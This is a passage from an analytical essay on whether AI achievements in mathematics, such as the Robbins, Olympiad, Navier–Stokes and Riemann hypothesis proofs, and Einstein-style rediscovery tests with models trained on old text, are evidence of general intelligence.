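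Messier research would be a more revealing test. Anthropic has pointed out that an agent can invalidate a biological result by taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, or by treating a partial genome as complete. The output may show no sign of the error. Field biologists and epidemiologists deal with such problems all the time, often wait months for feedback, and regularly find that they asked the wrong question. If one general model, with ordinary tools, kept choosing questions in several such fields, recorded its predictions in advance and published its failures, it would be very hard to name a narrow system that could do the same.

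## Proving open problems in mathematics

A computer can often check whether a finished mathematical proof is correct within minutes. This makes mathematics the purest case of machine discovery, because nobody has to argue about noisy data or wait for an experiment. It also makes mathematics the easiest subject in which to train a system to succeed.

A computer can check a proof only if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, which leaves no step to the reader's judgement. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean works in two stages. A large outer program translates what a person or an AI system has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against a few basic rules. A mistake in the large program usually does no harm, because the kernel will reject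 a faulty step. The kernel could also contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

The checker also makes training easier. A system attempts a proof, the checker returns a pass or a fail, and the training procedure makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. The system can practise on millions of problems because no person has to mark its attempts. Chollet argues that a developer with unlimited practice material for a task can train a system to any level of skill at it. An impressive proof may therefore mainly reflect how easy mathematics is to practise.

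### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

In October 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians for about sixty years, among them the logician Alfred Tarski. The conjecture is about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins asked in the 1930s whether all its laws follow from just three equations. With + for "or" and n for "not", they are

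x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Ordinary logic obeys the third equation. If x is true, both inner negations are false, so the whole expression is true. If x is false, one of the inner negations is true, so the whole expression is false. The hard part was to show that only a Boolean algebra could obey all three equations.

William McCune wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory. The program derived new equations by substituting equals for equals, simplified them with the ones it already had, and discarded any that grew too long. After about eight days it reached an equation that settled the question. The result also relied on human work. Steve Winker had already shown that finding two elements with a simple relation such as c + d = c would be enough, and McCune chose the settings for the search. The proof was short enough to check by hand.

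EQP could only manipulate equations. It could not have read the question in English, and the Riemann hypothesis would have been far outside its range. If someone in 1995 had proposed "a computer solves a famous open problem" as a sign of general AI, EQP would have met that test a year later, despite being as narrow as Deep Blue. A solved problem is weak evidence of generality by itself, so it is necessary to consider the kind of problem, the variety of problems the system can solve and the amount of human preparation.

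### The Olympiad by two routes

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for the world's best school pupils. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted that year's problems with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and a companion program for geometry. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements by the same kind of trial and error as DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero. For hard problems, it generated millions of similar ones and trained on those first.

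The two programs solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal result. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved the hardest of those four. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

A year later DeepMind switched to Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, to see how a model not built for mathematics would do. Deep Think solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. Eom Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slower because it has to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, whereas Deep Think can cite a known result, as a mathematician would.

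Specialised systems improved too. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists in its history a gold for Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover at the same 2025 Olympiad. Both systems worked in Lean. An observer therefore could not tell from a gold medal which kind of system had won it.

Deep Think's medal was the better evidence of general ability, because nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language for it and related models also write letters and software. But DeepMind had given it extra training on theorem proving and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

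### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath problems, like Olympiad problems, already have known answers. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors can't explain most of the rise.

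Meanwhile, language models had begun to solve open problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Journalist Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn n numbers into n other numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller suggested in 1939 that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another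 set of polynomials must reverse the rule. A counterexample is a rule that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place.

Anyone with a computer algebra program can check both properties of a proposed counterexample. Finding one may take deep insight, but a long and lucky search could also succeed. Solving a problem of this form is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning than producing a long proof.

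### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Problems it listed in 2000. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow can instead "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. The company supplied a version of its results in Lean.

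Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that, according to Understanding AI, is stronger than OpenAI's.

NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) reports that human mathematicians had still not confirmed OpenAI's claim by early December, and that critics had accused the company of giving others too little credit. *Türk asıllı matematikçi 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdü!* also describes the claim as less securely verified than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

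ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. The result is therefore little evidence of what one copy of the model could do on an ordinary budget, though the expense has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

### Hundreds of results, and VP against VNP

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". The number measures how quickly the company can produce mathematics, but not how often its system fails. Formal checking also leaves some doubt about the successes. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some Lean proofs from OpenAI had recently been found to have flaws, such as proving a theorem slightly different from the intended one or using an assumption beyond the standard ones.

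The question of what a formal proof has proved arose again on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It comes from the study of how many additions and multiplications a formula needs. Two formulas for an n × n table of numbers illustrate it:

determinant = Σ sign(σ) · a(1, σ(1)) · a(2, σ(2)) … a(n, σ(n))

permanent = Σ a(1, σ(1)) · a(2, σ(2)) … a(n, σ(n))

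Both sums run over every way σ of choosing one entry from each row and column, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. For a 20 × 20 table, each has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent. In 1979 Valiant conjectured that none exists. In his terms, the conjecture is that VP, the class of formulas with such shortcuts, differs from VNP, a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent. This is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, another of the seven Millennium Problems.

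VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, states that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match Valiant's question. The kernel then guarantees that a theorem is true, but no person has confirmed that it is the theorem the question asked for. The companies' proofs may well be correct, but until specialists have examined the formal statements, the proofs deserve less confidence than a proof of a statement that people wrote and vetted beforehand.

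VentureBeat also describes a 16-year-old student who solved combinatorial problems that autumn with an AI pipeline on her laptop. By Brundage's rule, her work may be the stronger sign of progress, because it didn't require a famous mathematician or a company's computing budget.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results concerns prime numbers. The zeta function begins as the sum

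ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to x, written π(x), can stray from a standard estimate, li(x). If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

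where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. For the first trillion numbers, the limit is about 1.1 million. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the actual error as 38,262, out of about 37.6 billion primes. Computers can count primes that far, but only a proof can guarantee the limit for numbers too large to check.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had produced a related result. The result raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to have real part ½ from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. At the time, Scientific American considered the hypothesis no closer to being solved, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way for those methods to lead to a solution.

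Alpöge began work on the Riemann Hypothesis with an internal version of Claude on 6 October. They reached a proof on 16 November, and he announced it four days later in a four-page note. In passages quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he chose to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and guided the work to an analogous situation where they might succeed. He credits Claude with the series of steps that followed, which left him "in awe".

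The one step he singles out builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's basic idea is to count points by constructing a function that vanishes at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones. If it vanishes M times at each of N points, then

N ≤ D / M

so a larger M gives a tighter limit on N. The usual way to test for a repeated zero is to differentiate the function, but nobody can differentiate a whole number.

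Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one automorphic form, a highly symmetrical function, into another, and each lift served as one repetition. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge expects this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

According to CzechCrunch, he also concedes that he does not know automorphic forms well, and the proof depends on them. He is therefore unlikely to have supplied all the difficult steps himself. Under the grades used for scientific discovery, Claude was a collaborator rather than an autonomous mathematician, because Alpöge chose the problem and found the setting in which the method worked. The model's failure in August suggests that his guidance mattered, although the October version may also have been stronger.

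This account of the division of labour depends on the word of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who made his announcement the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation for it. Outsiders do not have to trust him about whether the proof is correct, but they would need the full record of his exchanges with Claude to judge how much of the proof came from the model.

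### How the Lean community checked the proof

Alpöge released only the Lean code because he thought the available prose version was too unreadable to publish. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. No one could read that much in a reasonable time. Referees had already struggled to check a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. After four years, the panel of twelve would say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, and Hales then worked until 2014 to complete a formal version.

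The Lean community already knew that code can compile without proving what its author claims. In a December 2025 discussion, one member recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system to handle verified proofs, others immediately thought of many ways to cheat it (Lean community, 2025). On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean".

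The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement in full.

| Question | What could go wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | The code proves an easier theorem with the same name | They used Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
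| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Something in the code changes the meaning of the theorem | They isolated the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools |
| Is the proof valid? | The proof exploits a bug in Lean | They ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers on an inert copy |

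The first answer separates this case from Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP. People had stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before Claude proved it, as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

For the fourth question, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. In tests whose log Andrew Sutherland of MIT published, con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes, and nanoda, another independent checker, accepted it in about 28. Sutherland also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the author had not added the hypothesis as an assumption. Two further runs with the official kernel were still unfinished on 22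 November, according to ENTER.CO, but that kernel had already accepted every file separately.

Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of an error was "approximately zero". A woman who says she is a graduate student in physics drew wide attention online by claiming to have found a fatal flaw. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that, according to the experts, everything has held up. A credible refutation would now have to show which of the four answers is wrong.

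The verified result also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that it does not cover every wider version of the hypothesis.

### Understanding, the prize and a rival draft

A kernel can establish that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand it. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Maynard told the BBC he was "super excited" but found this "slightly unsatisfying". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio looked at an AI-assisted breakdown of the argument and thought it contained practically all the number theory of the past fifty years.

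It may not take long to understand the proof. Alpöge had predicted that others would greatly simplify it, and on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. VentureBeat reports that this version has also passed independent kernel checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written guides to both versions, but no journal had published a complete account for human readers by December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

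The Clay Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for solving the problem, still listed it as unsolved on its website on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not award the prize before December 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says it has not decided what to do, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The same wait would apply to a proof by a person, so the delay does not indicate doubt about this one.

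Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil drew attention to a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Zvi describes a 940-page manuscript that takes a different approach and that Masullo himself says is far from ready. HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* adds that no computer has checked it. If it is correct, one person was able to solve the problem without AI in 2026, and the AI-assisted proof will look less like a feat beyond human ability, although Claude would still have helped to finish that proof in six weeks.

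### A warning sign, or a talent for mathematics

In 2017 Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to leave room for an innocent explanation. He now regards an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a clear sign. In a statement that Zvi quotes, he calls the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and says that people had named it in advance over three decades. With earlier results, a sceptic could ask whether AI had solved famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That is much harder to argue about a problem that many people had singled out beforehand.

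He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade. He worries about the process that produced the proof. He argues that methods that can prove the hypothesis should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI systems.

People can name a milestone in advance without understanding what it would take to reach it, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did with chess. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. A language model and a number theorist proved it in six weeks. Those who thought only a superintelligence could do so had either overestimated the general ability required or failed to imagine a system so strong in one area.

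Lee's newsletter takes seriously the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. The same models might then solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The newsletter also treats Yudkowsky's view as possible. Bridson's view is closer to Yudkowsky's. He told the BBC that, in raw intellectual power, these systems can do anything people can.

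The proof is stronger evidence about the speed of progress than about generality. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that people and AI together might find a proof by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year. If someone had put that chance at 50 per cent because they expected much faster progress, the proof favours their view over the forecasters' by a factor of five. But both readings of the proof are compatible with very fast progress in mathematics, so the surprise does little to show which is right.

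The two views lead to different predictions about the same model's work outside mathematics. If Yudkowsky is right, the model should also be exceptionally good at other work that has a clear test, such as designing a molecule that a laboratory can measure. If its talent is confined to abstract subjects, it should do little better at such work than its predecessors. Software can't settle the question, because the model should succeed there on both views. The wedding can't settle it either, because Yudkowsky's argument covers only work with a clear test.

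There appear to be no public results showing how the internal version of Claude that Alpöge used performs on other work. Evidence from related models is mixed. Claude's protein designs passed a clear laboratory test for most targets, though specialist software did part of the work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on freelance projects, has risen from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41 per cent, so progress has not been limited to mathematics. But the best system still fails most of the projects, many of which would be routine for a competent professional.

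In the Riemann project, Claude helped produce an argument that every checker accepted, but not an explanation that Alpöge was willing to publish. In September, Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof Alpöge had sent him on the fluid equations as the most horrendous he had ever read, although Lean had verified it in August. In these two cases, at least, the models were much better at making a proof valid, which a computer can test, than at making it clear, for which no such test exists.

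## Rediscovering a past breakthrough

When an AI system solves an open problem, people can disagree about how hard the problem was. Historians know more about how hard past breakthroughs were, including who else tried and how long it took. In the Einstein test, organisers train a system only on what people knew before one of these breakthroughs, then see whether the system makes the breakthrough itself.

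Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he suggested a similar task in May, deriving special relativity from the physics known before 1905, and said current systems "clearly can't" do it.

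The 1911 cutoff makes the task easier than it looks. In 1907, Einstein published the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A system trained on those papers would start with his central physical idea and would mainly have to find the mathematics, while a system with a 1906 cutoff would have to find both.

### A protocol for the test

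*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing whether an AI system can rediscover a past scientific breakthrough. The developers fix the system's design and training method before a committee of scientists, historians and AI researchers reveals which breakthrough it has chosen. The committee supplies a dataset of everything available before the breakthrough and checks how the developers train the system on it. The system then receives the questions that led the original scientists to their discovery, worded so that they don't suggest an answer exists. It can request experiments, and a separate team returns the results if people of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce ideas formally equivalent to the breakthrough, or a theory that includes them.

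These rules block specific ways that a narrow system could pass the test. The dataset prevents the system from recalling the breakthrough, and choosing the breakthrough late stops developers from building a machine for that one discovery. Benrimoh and colleagues also avoid discoveries that they think people made by luck or exhaustive search, such as penicillin and the periodic table. Hassabis names his target in advance, so a developer could prepare a system for it with extensive practice in the geometry of curved spaces.

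The 2025 proposal treats a pass as a sign of potential superintelligence. A revised version, written with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. The revision addresses the more modest question of whether AI can produce transformative science. A system that passed could then be given all present knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough. The revision leaves open how many past breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

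### Yin's seven tests

*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) proposes seven tests for a system that may not be trained on human knowledge. Each test gives the system a simulator or a dataset, along with some mathematical software.

| Subject | What the system gets | What it must find |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | The position of any visible object in the sky at any time | Kepler's three laws, and that the planets orbit the Sun |
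| Motion | Control of the video game Minecraft | The law of inertia and the law of acceleration under gravity |
| Vibrating strings | Positions of points on simulated strings, but no calculus | The equation for the string's motion |
| Electromagnetism | A simulator of charges and fields, but no calculus | Maxwell's equations or an equivalent |
| Differential equations | Many equations with their solutions | A numerical method at least as accurate as the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method |
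| Data compression | A large body of text and functions for handling bits | Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes |
| Sorting | Lists before and after sorting, but no human-written programs | A program whose running time grows as n log n |

Yin thinks a system that passes most of the tests is on the right track to becoming an AI scientist. He leaves out chemistry, biology and geology because they need physical experiments, or background knowledge that might give the answers away.

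The ban on calculus excludes a specific shortcut. The equation for the string is

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the displacement at position x and time t. A program that already knew about derivatives could calculate both sides from the data and notice that they are proportional. Yin wants the system to invent the derivative. But he also lets it use SymPy, a software library that differentiates on command.

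In the motion test, Yin's sample program puts a stone block in mid-air and checks on it a second later. Stone blocks in Minecraft stay where the player puts them, so a system that relied on this experiment would conclude that there is no gravity.

An organiser could easily fix both faults, but would find it harder to stop a developer who has read Yin's list from writing a separate program for each answer. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a special-purpose system that rediscovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation from experimental data, without being given any physics in advance. That is close to passing the motion test, but nobody would expect the same system to invent a way of compressing text.

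### BACON and the planets

BACON, a much older program, shows how little a rediscovery can require. Written in 1978 and named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, it looked for regularities in tables of numbers. It divided one quantity by another if they rose together, multiplied them if one rose while the other fell, and stopped when it found a combination that stayed constant.

Two planets are enough to show how the method works. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the number of years it takes to complete an orbit.

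| Quantity | Mars | Jupiter | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.524 | 5.203 | |
| P | 1.881 | 11.86 | P rises with D, so divide D by P |
| D/P | 0.810 | 0.439 | This falls as D rises, so multiply it by D |
| D²/P | 1.235 | 2.283 | This rises as D/P falls, so multiply the two |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1.00 | Constant, so stop |

The last row is Kepler's third law, which people usually state the other way up, with the period squared over the distance cubed:

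Mars: 1.881² / 1.524³ = 3.54 / 3.54 = 1.00

Jupiter: 11.86² / 5.203³ = 140.7 / 140.9 = 1.00

*Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) lists other laws that a later version recovered, including Ohm's law of electrical resistance, Snell's law of refraction and the conservation of momentum.

The cognitive scientists David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that choosing the table was the discovery. As *Prediction and Inference* (2024) explains, Kepler started with the positions of planets as seen from the Earth, not a list of distances and periods, and had to guess which variables mattered. A position in the sky is only a direction, so an astronomer has to assume that the planets circle the Sun before working out how far each one is from it. That assumption was still controversial. *Effective Equations in complex systems* (2019) adds that a strong belief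 in mathematical harmony guided Kepler. He also had to work on the data, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) reports that he went through at least seventy rounds of calculation on the way to his first law.

Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon, who had helped develop BACON, gave 14 students the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods without saying what the numbers were. Four of them found Kepler's third law. Simon took such results as evidence that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving. They support the critics at least as well, because if a student can find the law in one sitting, most of the work that took Kepler years must have been done before the student saw the data.

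The experiment also gives a human pass rate, which is rare for a rediscovery. Four of the 14 students (29 per cent) found the law, while BACON finds it every time. If general systems did no better than the students, a pass would be evidence that the system was a narrow program. Yin's planet test is much better in this respect, because it supplies only positions in the sky.

General relativity required more than a good choice of variables. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) divides discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. Kepler's laws are equations, and general relativity is a framework. The paper gives examples of AI discoveries of the first two kinds, but has only a question mark in place of an example for frameworks.

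### Too little old text

No leading model of 2026 can take the Einstein test, because all of them were trained on text about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its later knowledge. The test requires a new model trained only on text that predates relativity, so it evaluates a way of building AI and provides little direct evidence about any product now in use.

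Researchers have trained several such models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from English text of 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard Library's digitised books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained theirs on text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. Luo and colleagues compared these models with modern ones on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which a random guesser would score about 25 per cent.

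| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | Modern web text | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | Modern text | 77% |

TypewriterLM has more than four times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as GPT-2 XL, yet it scores lower. The comparison is partly unfair to models trained on old texts, because some questions concern things those texts could not mention. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design shrank by roughly half. Still, a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to rediscover a theory of gravity.

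Transcription errors waste some of the available text. Software has to convert page images of everything printed before 1931 into characters, and in talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". For the same amount of computing, a model trained on such text achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent. Modern transcription software was more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts.

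Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which was far weaker than the models of 2026. A cutoff of 1911 would leave fewer tokens. The collection is also mainly in English, whereas Einstein published in German. Practice with a proof checker could make up for some of the missing text, since it doesn't require books. But someone would have to choose which mathematics the model practises, and that choice could give it a hint.

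### Later knowledge in old books

Even a carefully dated collection contains later knowledge. An 1880 book may have a modern introduction, and a library may have misdated a document. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google".

Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but an early version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Training such a model to converse can introduce more anachronisms. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and they concede that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each training answer to contain only words from the old passage on which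 it was based, plus a short list of function words.

They look for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of 2,344 historical events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P is the probability the model gives to the exact wording. Surprise rises for events after the old models' cutoffs but stays fairly flat for a modern model. This shows that the filtering worked on average, but a few leaked pages could still invalidate a physics test. If one token in a million of TypewriterLM's text came from after 1913, that would be 54,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 words, enough for a short textbook on relativity.

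### Hla's experiment

Hla spent about a month on the closest attempt at the test so far. He trained GPT-1900 further on old physics texts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it reason about observations that contradicted the physics it had learned. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal), the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay among these observations. The model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for them.

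At one point Hla's model concluded from experiments on light that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which resembles the quantum theory that Einstein applied to light in 1905. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Mentat reports that Hla attributed the near misses to "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition". He also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens, including Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, an important forerunner of special relativity. No public report appears to exist of any such model deriving either of Einstein's theories.

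Hla's verdict is fair, and the remark about light may be even less impressive than he thought. Isaac Newton argued in 1704 that light consists of small bodies, and nineteenth-century books often discussed his view. A model trained on them could produce the same phrase from memory.

The prompts also gave the model a lot of help. Physicists around 1900 had many odd measurements and did not know which were mistakes and which would overturn a theory. Giving the system only the important ones solves part of the problem for it. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against hints of this kind, but in one of their own sample questions they ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory that the system is supposed to find. The 2026 revision repeats the example.

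Rewards can also carry hints if the person or model that sets them has information about which explanation turned out to be right. The number of attempts matters too. The score of Hla's sixth version on his physics evaluation peaked at 0.58 during training, and he later developed a better eleventh version. This is a normal way to develop a model, but a fair test would need fresh questions at the end. The limits on time and computing that Benrimoh and colleagues want would help only if they included abandoned runs.

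A judge who knows the answer can easily read it into a vague sentence. For general relativity, a number would settle the matter. The theory predicts that starlight just grazing the Sun bends by an angle of

4GM / (c²R) = 1.75 arcseconds

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Einstein's 1911 method gives 2GM / (c²R), which is half as much. A system trained on text up to 1911 could copy the smaller angle from him, but it would have to derive the larger one.

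### Strong models and shorter gaps

Some proposals avoid limiting the training data to old text so that researchers can test the strongest models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know yet, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. The training data would be plentiful, but the pieces of a recent discovery are often already public, as they were in the gene-transfer case.

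*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, to separate rediscovery from recall. The puzzle writer must still decide which features of the problem matter, much as BACON's developers did when they chose its table of data. Invented worlds like those of ARIA leave more of that choice to the system, but they don't require it to find a new mathematical framework, which was Einstein's achievement.

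### What a failure would show

Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail the Einstein test. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström, physicists who proposed their own theories of gravity in the years before 1915, in effect failed it. Suppose one general system in a thousand would pass, and no narrow system would. A failure would then lower the probability that a system is general from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent.

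The Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that Einstein was an exception among people, so a system that passed the test would be superintelligent and far beyond AGI. Hassabis could reply that he defines AGI by the full range of human abilities, and one human did discover general relativity. But by that definition, passing a test in physics alone would not be enough to show AGI.

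Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail this test and still become superintelligent, since people in earlier centuries left much less data than a modern model uses. A control model trained on recent text would help to separate lack of data from lack of insight. Levine and colleagues trained one for talkie, which was trained on old text, using the same design and amount of computing. If a control trained on texts about relativity could not explain it properly, the older model's failure to discover it would show only that both models were weak.

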